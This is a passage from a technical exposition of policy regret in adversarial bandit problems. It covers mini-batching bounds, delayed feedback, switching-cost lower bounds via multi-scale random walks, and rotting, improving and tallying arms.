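Suppose the inner strategy has a pseudo-regret of at most R(J) over J rounds against every adaptive opponent, where R does not decrease as J grows. If τ > m, then the policy regret of the batched strategy against every m-memory-bounded opponent is at most

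$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

**Step 1: the inner game.** Let J be the number of complete batches, T/τ rounded down, and let $Z_j$ be the arm the gambler holds in batch j. Write $g_j(Z_1, \dots, Z_j)$ for the average loss in that batch. The inner strategy is playing an ordinary bandit game of J rounds with these losses, so for every arm y,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(Z_1, \dots, Z_j) - \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(Z_1, \dots, Z_{j-1}, y)\right] \le R(J).$$

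**Step 2: back to single rounds.** Multiplying both sides by τ turns the first sum into the gambler's actual loss over the first Jτ rounds. In the second sum, $\tau g_j(Z_1, \dots, Z_{j-1}, y)$ is the loss the gambler would have had in batch j if it had made its real picks before that batch and played y throughout it.

**Step 3: let the opponent forget.** After m rounds of holding y, the opponent remembers nothing but y. From then until the end of the batch, the losses are exactly those of someone who has played y since round 1. In the first m rounds they may differ, but by at most 1 per round. Hence

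$$\tau g_j(Z_1, \dots, Z_{j-1}, y) \le \sum_{t \text{ in batch } j} f_t(y, \dots, y) + m.$$

**Step 4: add up.** Combining the three steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{J\tau} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t)\right] - \sum_{t=1}^{J\tau} f_t(y, \dots, y) \le \tau R(J) + Jm.$$

Fewer than τ rounds remain after the last complete batch, and they add at most τ. Since J ≤ T/τ, this proves the bound.

Step 3 converts ordinary regret into policy regret. The rival now switches to y for a whole batch of τ rounds, which gives the opponent time to react, so the comparison is wrong only in the first m rounds of each batch.

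The inner strategy needs only a pseudo-regret bound because the benchmark $\sum_t f_t(y, \dots, y)$ does not depend on the gambler's draws. The best arm is therefore the same in every run, and the proof can fix it before averaging in step 1. The threshold opponent raises Exp3's expected regret by making the best arm depend on the draws, which cannot happen with this benchmark.

The inner bound must hold against opponents that react, because the losses at the start of a batch may depend on the arm held in the previous batch. Arora and colleagues note that the losses don't depend on earlier batches when τ > m, so a bound against 1-memory-bounded opponents is enough.

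### The rate for Exp3

For Exp3, Arora and colleagues use the bound $R(J) = \sqrt{7JK\ln K}$. The first term of the theorem is then $\sqrt{7K\ln K \cdot T\tau}$. It grows with τ because longer batches leave the inner strategy fewer decisions to learn from. The second term, Tm/τ, shrinks with τ because the gambler crosses fewer boundaries between batches. With

$$\tau = \left(\frac{T}{7K\ln K}\right)^{1/3}$$

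the first term is $(7K\ln K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and the second is m times as large. The policy regret is therefore at most

$$(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus a remainder of order $T^{1/3}$. Up to logarithmic factors, no strategy can improve on the power $T^{2/3}$, even for m = 1.

If K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, then 7K ln K is about 161, so τ is about 18 and the leading term is about 54,400(m + 1). For m = 1, the leading term is about 0.11 per round. The sharper bound $\sqrt{2JK\ln K}$ for Exp3 would allow batches of 28 rounds and reduce the leading term to about 35,800(m + 1).

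Such guarantees become useful only after many rounds. With ten arms and m = 1, the formula with the constant 7 guarantees an average policy regret below 0.01 only after about 1.3 billion rounds. The corresponding bound on ordinary regret, without batches, reaches the same level after 1.6 million.

The formula for τ does not contain m, so the gambler can set τ without knowing how far back the opponent looks. But the bound grows in proportion to m + 1, and it applies only while m is below τ. A gambler who knows m can use longer batches. Minimising the sum of the first two terms gives $\tau = (2m)^{2/3}(T/(7K\ln K))^{1/3}$, and the bound then grows only like $m^{1/3}$. The table gives the leading terms for ten arms and a million rounds.

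| Memory m | Bound with τ ≈ 18 | Best τ if m is known | Bound with that τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109,000 | 29 | 103,000 |
| 5 | 327,000 | 85 | 176,000 |
| 10 | 599,000 | 135 | 222,000 |
| 100 | none | 628 | 477,000 |

A gambler who knows m can also leave the first m losses of each batch out of the average it reports to the inner strategy. The remaining losses depend only on the arm it is holding, so the inner strategy faces an oblivious opponent and needs no guarantee against adaptive ones. Arora and colleagues used this for linear bandits. The inner bound they had against adaptive opponents was of order $J^{2/3}$, which gives a policy regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Using a better strategy for oblivious opponents reduced the policy regret to order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. In general, an inner bound of order $J^q$ gives a policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

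The comparison can also be with a rival that changes arms up to s times during the game. Each change disrupts at most one batch, which adds sτ to the bound. With Exp3.S as the inner strategy, the policy regret is still of order $T^{2/3}$ for any fixed s.

### Losses that arrive late

A company that shows an advertisement today may get clicks from it for several days, mixed with clicks from the advertisements it shows tomorrow. Wan, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback*, let the opponent split the loss from each pick into d parts, which arrive one per round, starting with the round of the pick. The gambler sees only the sum of the parts that arrive in each round. The opponent may choose both the losses and the split in response to earlier picks.

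In this setting no gambler can keep even ordinary regret low. Wan and colleagues prove this with two arms, d = 2 and m = 1. The opponent secretly chooses one arm, Z, by flipping a fair coin. In odd rounds Z has loss 0 and the other arm has loss 1, but the gambler sees its loss one round late. In even rounds both arms have loss 1 if the gambler played Z in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and the gambler sees its loss immediately.

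| Pick in the odd round | Loss in the odd round | Loss in the even round | What the gambler sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 |
| The other arm | 1 | 0 | 0, then 1 |

The gambler sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on whatever it does, so it never learns which arm is Z. On average, it picks the wrong arm in half of the odd rounds. Given the losses that occurred, Z was better by 1 in each of those rounds, so the pseudo-regret is at least T/4, or 25,000 in a game of 100,000 rounds.

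The policy regret, however, is 0, because the total loss over each pair of rounds is exactly 1 whatever the gambler chooses. The first-pick opponent caused a large policy regret with no ordinary regret, and this opponent does the reverse.

Mini-batching keeps policy regret low here too. Losses from one batch now spill over into the next, so the average that the gambler reports can exceed 1, and Wan and colleagues cap it at 1. If τ is larger than both m and d and divides T, the policy regret is at most

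$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + (2d + m - 2)\frac{T}{\tau} + d - 1.$$

When d = 1, no losses arrive late and the middle term is Tm/τ, as before. If m = 1 and each loss can spread over three rounds, the middle term is five times as large. With Exp3 as the inner algorithm, the rate is $\max\{m, d\}\,K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms, and the gambler doesn't need to know m or d.

In *Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2020) had already achieved regret of order $T^{2/3}$ without knowing d, by running Exp3 in batches that get longer over time. In their model, the total payoff of each pick is fixed in advance, and only how it is spread over time may depend on the gambler's past picks. Wan and colleagues prove that even this reaction forces regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. If the spread is also fixed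 in advance, regret of order $\sqrt{dKT}$ is possible, because the gambler can use random batch lengths that the opponent did not foresee.

### Grouping histories into classes

Mini-batching competes with the best single arm, but in some games every arm is bad when played every time. *Adaptive Bandits* (Maillard and Munos, 2011) uses HIV treatment as a motivating example. The virus becomes resistant to any drug that a patient takes for long, so doctors have to alternate between drugs.

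Their simplest example has two arms. An arm gives a loss of 1 if the gambler also played it in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and the first round's loss is 0. Alternating between the arms gives a total loss of 0, while staying with one gives T − 1. (The paper gives the total reward from a constant arm as T/2, but under the stated rule only the first round earns a reward, so the total is 1.) A gambler who holds each arm for 18 rounds loses 1 in at least 17 of every 18 rounds. Its policy regret is still not positive, because playing a single arm throughout would have done no better.

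Maillard and Munos let the gambler sort all possible histories into C classes, for example by the last arm picked. The gambler runs a separate copy of Exp3 for each class and in each round uses and updates only the copy for the current class. The benchmark is the best rule that assigns one arm to each class.

If class c comes up $T_c$ times, its copy has an ordinary regret of order $\sqrt{KT_c\ln K}$. The sum over classes is largest when all classes come up equally often, which leads to a total of at most

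$$\frac{3}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{CKT\ln K}.$$

For some groupings into C classes, an opponent can force a regret of $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{CKT}$ on any gambler. The alternating game has two classes, "just played arm 1" and "just played arm 2", and the first round can go in either. Each copy has one arm that always gives zero loss, so the gambler's expected total loss over a million rounds is at most about 3,500.

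The gambler needs $K^m$ classes to cover every opponent that looks back m rounds, where K is the number of arms. With ten arms and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 32,000 for m = 1 and 322,000 for m = 3. For m = 4, it exceeds the number of rounds.

Arora and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. The benchmark is still a form of ordinary regret, because it applies the rival rule to the history that the gambler's real picks produced. The earlier opponent, for example, assigns a loss of 1 to both arms after a pick of arm 1. Within each class, both arms have the same loss, so every gambler has zero regret by this measure, including one who always plays arm 1 and loses T − 1. The copies of Exp3 learn which arm to pick within each class, but not which picks lead to classes with lower losses.

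When the right grouping is unknown, Maillard and Munos run a version of the strategy for each candidate grouping and combine their recommendations with Exp4, a relative of Exp3 that learns which versions to rely on. Each version recommends an arm but receives only the payoff of the arm that the combined strategy drew, so it learns more slowly. The regret is of order $T^{2/3}(CK\ln K)^{1/3}\sqrt{\ln N}$ for N candidate groupings, where C is the largest number of classes in any of them.

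In simulations with two arms and 500 rounds, the combined strategy clearly beat the standard ones against opponents that rewarded a change of arm every round or every two rounds. A strategy that remembered two picks also did well against an opponent that used only one, but a strategy that remembered one pick did badly against an opponent that used two.

### Arms that wear out or improve

Policy regret can be manageable even without bounded memory. In *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (2016), Heidari, Kearns and Roth let an arm's payoff depend on every earlier play of that arm, however long ago, but on nothing else. The arms are workers who do one small task after another. Someone who transcribes number plates gets bored and makes more mistakes over time, while someone who traces neurons in brain images improves with practice. Payoffs have no noise, and regret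 is measured against the best possible plan for all T rounds, which may use several arms.

Suppose first that all arms wear out, meaning that an arm's loss never decreases from one play of that arm to the next. The gambler plays every arm once, then always picks the arm whose most recent loss was lowest. Here is a game of six rounds with two such arms.

| Number of the play | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
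|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of arm A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of arm B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The gambler tries A and then B, losing 0 and 0.2. It returns to A, whose last loss was lower, and loses 0.1. It plays A again and loses 0.6. B's last loss is now lower, so the gambler plays B twice, losing 0.3 and 0.4. Its total loss is 1.6. The best plan, which plays A twice and B four times, loses 1.5, so the policy regret is 0.1. Playing only A would have lost 3.6, and playing only B would have lost 2.7.

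The gambler's only mistake was its third play of A, which it made because it could not know that A was about to get worse. In general, only the final play of an arm can be a mistake of this kind. Suppose the gambler plays A more often than the best plan does, and B less often. Each time it returns to A, A's last loss is no higher than B's, and further plays of B would have had losses at least as high as B's last one. So every extra play of A except the final one adds no more loss than the play of B it replaces. The gambler therefore wastes at most one round per arm, and its policy regret is at most K, however long the game lasts.

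No strategy can guarantee many fewer than K mistakes, where K is the number of arms. Suppose every arm has loss 0 the first time it is played, and all but one have loss 1 on every later play. The gambler has to play arms a second time to find the good one, and makes (K − 1)/2 mistakes on average.

When payoffs are noisy, one recent loss is a poor guide, so the gambler has to average over several plays, although the older ones may be out of date. *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* handles this by comparing averages over longer and longer windows. If the decay is bounded, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms, the same as when the arms do not decay.

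Improving arms are harder, because the best arm may start out as the worst. In an example by Heidari and colleagues, arm 1 has a loss of 1 − i/T on its i-th play, and arm 2 always has a loss of 0.9. A gambler who always plays arm 2 has no ordinary regret, because arm 1's loss drops below 0.9 only after T/10 plays. But always playing arm 1 would have brought its loss down to 0 by the last round. Over 100,000 rounds, the policy regret is about 40,000.

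When all arms improve, the best plan uses a single arm throughout, and the gambler's task is to find it. Heidari and colleagues assume diminishing returns, meaning that each play improves an arm by no more than the play before did. The gambler plays all remaining arms equally often and computes two forecasts for each:

- The pessimistic forecast assumes that the arm stops improving now.
- The optimistic forecast assumes that it keeps improving at its latest rate until its loss is 0.

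The gambler drops an arm once its optimistic forecast is no better than another arm's pessimistic forecast. If it takes S plays of each arm to rule out all but the best, the policy regret is at most KS.

In the example, this happens after about 10,600 plays of each arm, and the policy regret falls from 40,000 to about 8,900. It remains proportional to T because arm 1 improves more slowly in longer games. If the curves stay the same while T grows, the policy regret is sublinear, though the theorem gives no rate. The dependence on KS is unavoidable because, if all arms improve identically for S plays and then all but one stall, the gambler has to train about half of them before finding the good one.

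### Counting recent plays

Heidari and colleagues left open the case of arms that first improve and then wear out. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) allows curves of any shape, provided that old plays stop mattering. In a *tallying bandit*, an arm's average loss depends only on how often the gambler has played it in the last m rounds, including the current one. Such an opponent has a memory of m − 1 in the sense used above. For example, a viewer may enjoy the second thriller in a week more than the first, be tired of thrillers by the fifth, and want them again a month later.

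The benchmark is again the best sequence of picks. Malik and colleagues show with two examples that bounding the opponent's memory is not enough to let a gambler compete with it. In the first, an opponent with no memory tosses a coin each round to decide which of two arms has loss 0 and which has loss 1. The best sequence has zero total loss, but every gambler loses T/2 on average. To exclude such opponents, the rule that turns recent picks into losses must stay the same throughout the game.

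In the second example, the rule stays the same. The opponent chooses a secret code of m − 1 picks from two arms. Picking arm 1 immediately after entering the code gives no loss, and every other pick gives a loss of 1. With m = 21, there are about a million possible codes. A gambler who knew the code could avoid a loss once every 21 rounds, but one who doesn't should expect to search for it for a very long time.

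A tallying opponent cannot use a code, because neither the order of recent picks nor picks of other arms affect an arm's loss. The gambler has only mK numbers to learn. With ten arms and m = 5, that is 50 numbers, compared with 100,000 sequences of five picks. If there is no noise, the gambler can play each arm m times in a row, record the losses, and work out the best plan for the rest of the game. Learning takes at most mK rounds, and the opponent forgets the trial plays within m more.

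With noisy losses, Malik and colleagues give a strategy whose regret is of order $mK\sqrt T$ with high probability, up to logarithms. They also prove that no strategy can do better than order $\sqrt{mKT}$. For ten arms, m = 5 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 50,000 and 7,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The regret grows more slowly with T than the $T^{2/3}$ of mini-batching and is measured against a stronger benchmark, but both improvements are possible only because the opponent cannot change its rule during the game. The results also assume that the gambler knows m, and they cover how many rounds it needs, not how long it takes to compute the plan.

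### Opponents that react only a little

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* limits the size of the opponent's reactions but not its memory. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest difference in any arm's average loss in round t between two possible histories. The paper assumes controlled adaptivity, which means that for some constant C, the $\varepsilon_t$ over any n consecutive rounds add up to at most $C\sqrt n$. With C = 1 and a million rounds, reactions can shift losses by at most 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per round on average.

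This condition and bounded memory exclude different opponents. A casino that always charges for changing arms remembers only one pick, but its reactions are too large to satisfy the condition. An opponent that raises every later loss by 0.0001 after a bad first pick satisfies the condition with C = 1 in any game of up to 100 million rounds, even though it remembers that pick forever.

The paper bounds only pseudo-regret, but under its assumption a bound on policy regret follows at once. As with the investor too small to move the market, the two measures differ by at most the total amount by which past picks can shift the losses, here $C\sqrt T$. This argument does not depend on what the gambler sees, so it also applies to Exp3 with bandit feedback, whose policy regret is then at most

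$$\sqrt{2KT\ln K} + C\sqrt T.$$

For ten arms, a million rounds and C = 1, that is about 7,800, with no need for batches.

The paper's strategy, COMPASS-Hedge, requires full information. It is designed to do well against the best arm without falling far behind a trusted baseline, such as a standard medical treatment. The gambler mixes the baseline with Hedge, giving Hedge a very small share at first and increasing it only after the baseline has done clearly worse than some other choice. Its pseudo-regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}\,(\ln T)^2$ under controlled adaptivity, and its regret relative to the baseline is of order $(\ln T)^2$ in any environment.

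The second guarantee is also measured on the losses that actually occurred. Even under controlled adaptivity, a gambler who had followed the baseline from the start could have lost up to $C\sqrt T$ less than the baseline's total on those losses. For long games, $C\sqrt T$ is much larger than $(\ln T)^2$.

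## A casino that charges for changing arms

The simplest opponent with a memory is an oblivious one that also charges a fee. It fills a table of losses before the game and adds 1 whenever the gambler plays a different arm from the round before:

$$f_t(x_{t-1}, x_t) = \ell_t(x_t) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_t \ne x_{t-1}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The opponent needs to remember only one pick, and its reaction is completely predictable. Such fees are common. An investor pays a commission to sell one stock and buy another, and a factory loses time when it reconfigures a production line. (A round can now cost up to 2, but halving every cost would bring it back to the usual range.)

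Someone who plays one arm throughout never pays a fee, so policy regret is the gambler's total loss from the table, plus the number of changes, minus the smallest column total. Ordinary regret is misleading here. Suppose arm 1 always has a loss of 0.51 and arm 2 always has a loss of 0.50, and the gambler plays arm 1 a million times. The policy regret is 10,000. But ordinary regret is calculated using the gambler's real history, where the previous play was always arm 1, so switching to arm 2 would incur a fee in every round after the first. This makes arm 2 look far worse than arm 1, and the ordinary regret is 0.

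Exp3 does badly against fees because it draws its arm afresh in every round. If two arms always cost the same, Exp3 pays more than 400,000 fees in a million rounds, by a rough calculation. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that some table forces any given strategy whose regret without fees is of order $\sqrt T$ to change arms in a constant share of rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

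Mini-batching, which changes arms only between batches, keeps the policy regret at order $T^{2/3}$. The random-walk constructions below show that no strategy can do much better.

### Two arms on one random walk

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved the first lower bound of this order in 2013, with two arms. The loss of arm 1 follows a random walk: in each round it moves up or down by a fresh draw $\xi_t$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loss of arm 2 follows the same walk, shifted up or down by a small gap ε. A coin toss before the game decides the direction:

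$$\ell_t(1) = \xi_1 + \dots + \xi_t, \qquad \ell_t(2) = \ell_t(1) \pm \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = T^{-1/3}.$$

While the gambler stays on one arm, it sees only the steps of the walk, which are the same whichever arm is better. When it switches from arm 1 to arm 2, the loss changes by $\xi_t + \varepsilon$ or $\xi_t - \varepsilon$, depending on which arm is better. Each switch therefore gives one measurement of the gap, with noise of standard deviation 1.

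In a game of a million rounds the gap is 0.01. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so the gambler needs about 10,000 changes to bring the noise down to the size of the gap, and pays 10,000 in fees. With far fewer changes, the gambler is nearly guessing and spends about half the game on the worse arm, losing 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000.

The table shows what happens to a gambler who alternates between the arms at the start, then settles on the arm that looks better.

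| Changes | Chance of settling on the better arm | Fees | Loss from playing the worse arm | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 58% | 400 | 4,200 | 4,600 |
| 2,500 | 69% | 2,500 | 3,100 | 5,600 |
| 10,000 | 84% | 10,000 | 1,600 | 11,600 |

The opponent chooses the gap between the arms so that the gambler loses a lot either by searching for the better arm or by ignoring the difference. If the gap were 0.1, the gambler could find the better arm with a few hundred changes. If it were 0.001, the gambler could ignore the difference and lose only 500.

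### Proof of the lower bound

Let $N$ be the expected number of changes, counting the first pick as one. Each change gives a normally distributed reading with mean $\varepsilon$ if one arm is better and $-\varepsilon$ if the other is. The relative entropy between these two distributions is $(2\varepsilon)^2/2 = 2\varepsilon^2$. Rounds without a change add nothing, so the relative entropy over the whole game is $2\varepsilon^2 N$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ between the two cases.

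The expected number of rounds on arm 2 can therefore differ by at most $T\varepsilon\sqrt N$. Averaged over the coin toss, the gambler spends at least $\frac T2(1 - \varepsilon\sqrt N)$ rounds on the worse arm, and so

$$P_T \ge N + \frac{\varepsilon T}{2}\left(1 - \varepsilon\sqrt N\right) = N - \tfrac12 T^{1/3}\sqrt N + \tfrac12 T^{2/3}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $N = T^{2/3}/16$, where it equals $\frac{7}{16}T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds that is 4,375, slightly below the best row of the table. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use a looser argument that gives $T^{2/3}/10$ for the random opponent. They then show that some fixed table with limited jumps from round to round forces at least $T^{2/3}/40$.

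### Keeping the losses between 0 and 1

The random walk does not stay between 0 and 1. After a million steps, it is typically about 1,000 away from where it started. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore let the range of losses drift over time, as long as the arms' losses stay close together within each round. They showed that the known upper bounds still hold after this change, up to logarithmic factors. But the $T^{2/3}$ rate might have come from the wider range of losses, and they left the case of losses between 0 and 1 open.

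An ordinary random walk would need steps of about 0.001 to stay within range for a million rounds, and with steps that small, a gap of 0.01 between the arms would be obvious after a single change. Independent noise around a fixed average would stay in range, but the gambler could learn both arms' averages with only one change, by playing one arm for many rounds and then the other.

Dekel and colleagues solved this with a *multi-scale random walk*. The walk's value in round t is its value in an earlier "parent" round plus a fresh normal draw. The parent of t is t minus the largest power of 2 that divides t.

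| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Round 180, for example, has parent 176, whose parent is 160, then 128, then 0. The value in round 180 is the sum of only 4 draws, whereas an ordinary walk would sum 180. In a game of a million rounds, no value is a sum of more than 20 draws, so the walk hardly drifts.

The gambler learns about the gap from a round only if it played a different arm in that round's parent. If it changes arms between rounds 4 and 5, it can compare rounds 5 and 6 with round 4. It learns nothing new from round 7, because it played the same arm in that round's parent, round 6. In a million rounds, one change can fall between at most 20 rounds and their parents. The gambler can therefore learn more from a change than in the ordinary walk, but only by a logarithmic factor.

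Dekel and colleagues centre the walk on 1/2 and make its steps small enough that all losses stay between 1/6 and 5/6 with probability at least 5/6. They cut off any value outside [0,1]. One arm chosen at random gets a slightly lower loss than the rest. For K arms, every strategy then has a policy regret of at least

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{100\log_2 T}.$$

The theorem's bound is only about 6 for two arms and a million rounds, so it is informative about the rate of growth but not about games of ordinary length. A fee of $c$ instead of 1 multiplies the rate by $c^{1/3}$, so a fee eight times as high only doubles it.

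### Learning more from each change

A factor of about ln T remained between this lower bound and the best upper bound until November 2026. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that the best possible rate for long games is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\bigl(\ln(2 + T/K)\bigr)^{2/3}}.$$

Mini-batching is therefore slightly wasteful. It weights every round of a batch equally, although the losses just before and just after a change are more informative because they share most of their noise. Gan's strategy changes between two arms at a random moment in each block. It then compares the average loss over 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds on either side of the change, and weights these comparisons equally. The rounds nearest the change count most because they enter every comparison.

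Holding one arm for many rounds also makes the estimates noisier when high losses persist. To compensate, the gambler sometimes takes a short "detour" to a freshly drawn arm, with a probability that rises with the loss just seen. When losses stay high, leaving early lowers the expected loss enough to offset the extra noise. The gambler changes arms at most four times within a block.

Gan also points out that the result refutes an optimality claim in *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (Rouyer, Seldin and Cesa-Bianchi, 2021). The bound for that paper's strategy lacks the logarithm, so it is not within a constant factor of optimal. The improvement matters only in very long games. With ten arms and a million rounds, for example, the strategy in Gan's proof plays one fixed arm throughout.

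### Rates by type of opponent

The table gives the best possible growth of policy regret for a fixed number of arms, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Opponent | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, plus a fee for each change | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers one pick | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers a fixed number of picks, two or more | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
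| Remembers everything | $T$ | $T$ |

The last row includes the opponent that punishes a bad first pick forever. When Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues published their version of the table in 2013, one entry was still open. The rate with full information and an opponent that remembers one pick was known only to lie between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$. Feng and Loh (2018) showed that it is $T^{2/3}$ in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*.

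### Why full information helps against a fee

Without fees, seeing only one loss per round increases regret by a factor that depends on $K$, but regret still grows like $\sqrt T$. Bandit feedback makes regret grow faster than $\sqrt T$ when switching arms carries a fee, even with two arms. According to Dekel and colleagues, this was the first proof that bandit feedback changes the growth rate for a small, fixed set of arms.

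A gambler who sees every arm's loss can compare the arms without switching between them. In the random-walk game, the gambler would find the better arm after one round by subtracting one loss from the other. The gambler still has to avoid changing arms too often, and the shrinking dartboard strategy (Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler, 2010) does this by slightly modifying Hedge. After a loss of ℓ on the current arm, the gambler stays with probability $e^{-\eta\ell}$ and otherwise draws a new arm from Hedge's updated probabilities.

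In each round, every arm then has exactly the same probability as under Hedge, so the expected loss against a fixed table is the same. But the gambler draws a new arm with probability at most η per round, so it pays at most ηT in fees on average. Adding this to Hedge's usual bound gives

$$P_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} + \eta T.$$

With two arms, a million rounds and the best η, about 0.0008, this is about 1,770.

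The difference is just as clear if changes are free but limited in number. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) shows that with at most $S$ changes, the best regret under bandit feedback is of order $T\sqrt{K/S}$, up to logarithms. With two arms, a million rounds and 1,000 changes, this regret is about 45,000, ignoring constants. With full information, 1,000 changes are enough for regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, or about 830.

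In some games, playing one arm also reveals the losses of certain others, so the feedback lies between the two kinds. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* that when changing arms costs money, these games keep the rate $\sqrt T$ if, for any two arms, playing at least one of them reveals the losses of both. If any pair fails this condition, the rate is $T^{2/3}$, provided that each arm's loss can be seen by playing at least one arm.

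Regret of order $\sqrt T$ is therefore possible when three arms are arranged in a circle and playing each one reveals its own loss and the next arm's, even though no arm reveals all three losses. But if one arm reveals all three losses and the other two reveal only their own, the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, because the gambler cannot compare those two arms without switching between them or playing the third.

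The smallest game that passes the test has two arms, a revealing arm that shows both losses and a blind arm that shows nothing. The gambler plays the blind arm by default and, in each round there, starts a visit to the revealing arm with probability $1/\sqrt T$. The visit continues as long as the revealing arm's total loss since the visit began is lower than the blind arm's. A visit that ends therefore adds at most 1 in extra loss and 2 in switching fees. With a million rounds, the gambler makes at most about 1,000 visits on average, so it does at most about 3,000 worse than the blind arm. If the revealing arm is better in the long run, the gambler soon begins a visit that lasts to the end of the game.

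### Why full information fails against other short memories

Keeping changes rare is enough against a fee, and mini-batching works against any short memory by making changes rare. One might therefore expect a full-information gambler to achieve $\sqrt T$ against every opponent with a short memory. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that it cannot, with an opponent that remembers two picks. They take the table $\ell_t$ from the random-walk game and charge everything one round late:

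$$f_t = \ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{t-1} \ne x_{t-2}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The current pick does not appear in this formula, so all arms have the same loss in every round. Seeing all the losses therefore gives the gambler no more information than seeing its own, and it faces the same problem as in the bandit game with fees. Its policy regret is again at least of order $T^{2/3}$, while its ordinary regret is 0, as it was against the opponent that punished the first pick.

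Feng and Loh removed one of the two remembered picks by delaying only the loss from the table and charging the fee immediately. The arms' costs now differ only by the fee, which the gambler already knows. Feng and Loh also use the multi-scale walk, so the losses taken from the table stay between 0 and 1.

### Losses drawn afresh each round

All these lower bounds need losses that depend on one another across rounds. If each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the gambler can learn an arm's average by staying on it, so very few changes are enough. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a strategy that works in stages, with $T^{1-2^{-s}}$ rounds in stage s. Each stage plays every remaining arm in one unbroken run, then drops the arms that did clearly worse.

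With a million rounds, the first four stages last about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 rounds, and a fifth fills the rest. With two arms, the player therefore changes arms at most ten times. An arm that survives a stage of n rounds can be only about $1/\sqrt n$ worse than the best arm. The lengths are chosen so that the next stage adds about $\sqrt T$ to the regret.

The number of stages grows like ln ln T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues state a regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln\ln\ln T}$, but summing over the stages in their proof seems to require another factor of ln ln T, which is about 2.6 for a million rounds. Either way, the rate is close to $\sqrt T$. The number of changes is also about as small as it can be, because *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2019) proves that any strategy with a regret near $\sqrt{KT}$ on such losses needs order K ln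 ln T changes.

A gambler who doesn't know which kind of losses they face can use one strategy for both. *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (Amir, Azov and colleagues, 2022) gives a strategy whose regret, including fees, is of order $T^{2/3}$ against any fixed table, up to logarithms. If the arms' average losses differ by a constant gap Δ, its regret is of order $\ln T/\Delta^2$ when that is smaller. For Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\ln T/\Delta^2$ is about 1,400.

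### When the losses react too

So far the opponent has fixed its table of losses in advance and reacted to the gambler only through the fee. Altschuler and Talwar describe what happens if the losses before the fee can also depend on the gambler's past choices. If regret means realised regret plus the gambler's fees, the opponent can then force regret proportional to T, even with two arms and full information.

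Their opponent charges nothing in round 1. In every later round, the arm the gambler has just played costs 1 and the other arm costs 0. A gambler who stays pays the loss of 1, and a gambler who changes arms pays the fee of 1. It pays T − 1 in total whatever it does. But only one arm costs 1 in each of those rounds, so the better arm's total is at most half as much. The regret is at least

$$(T-1) - \frac{T-1}{2} = \frac{T-1}{2},$$

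or about 500,000 in a million rounds. If changes are free but limited to S, the gambler can avoid the loss at most S times, and the regret is at least (T − 1)/2 − S. Altschuler and Talwar therefore consider only oblivious losses in the rest of their paper.

This result is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ in the table of rates because the two use different measures. Every gambler's policy regret here is 0, since someone who always played one arm would also pay 1 in every round after the first.

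The regret is linear because the comparison applies fees to the gambler but not to the comparison arm, while still using losses that depended on the gambler's changes. If the fee also applied to the comparison arm whenever the gambler had just played the other arm, that arm too would cost 1 in every round after the first, and the ordinary regret would be 0.

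## A partner who plays tit for tat

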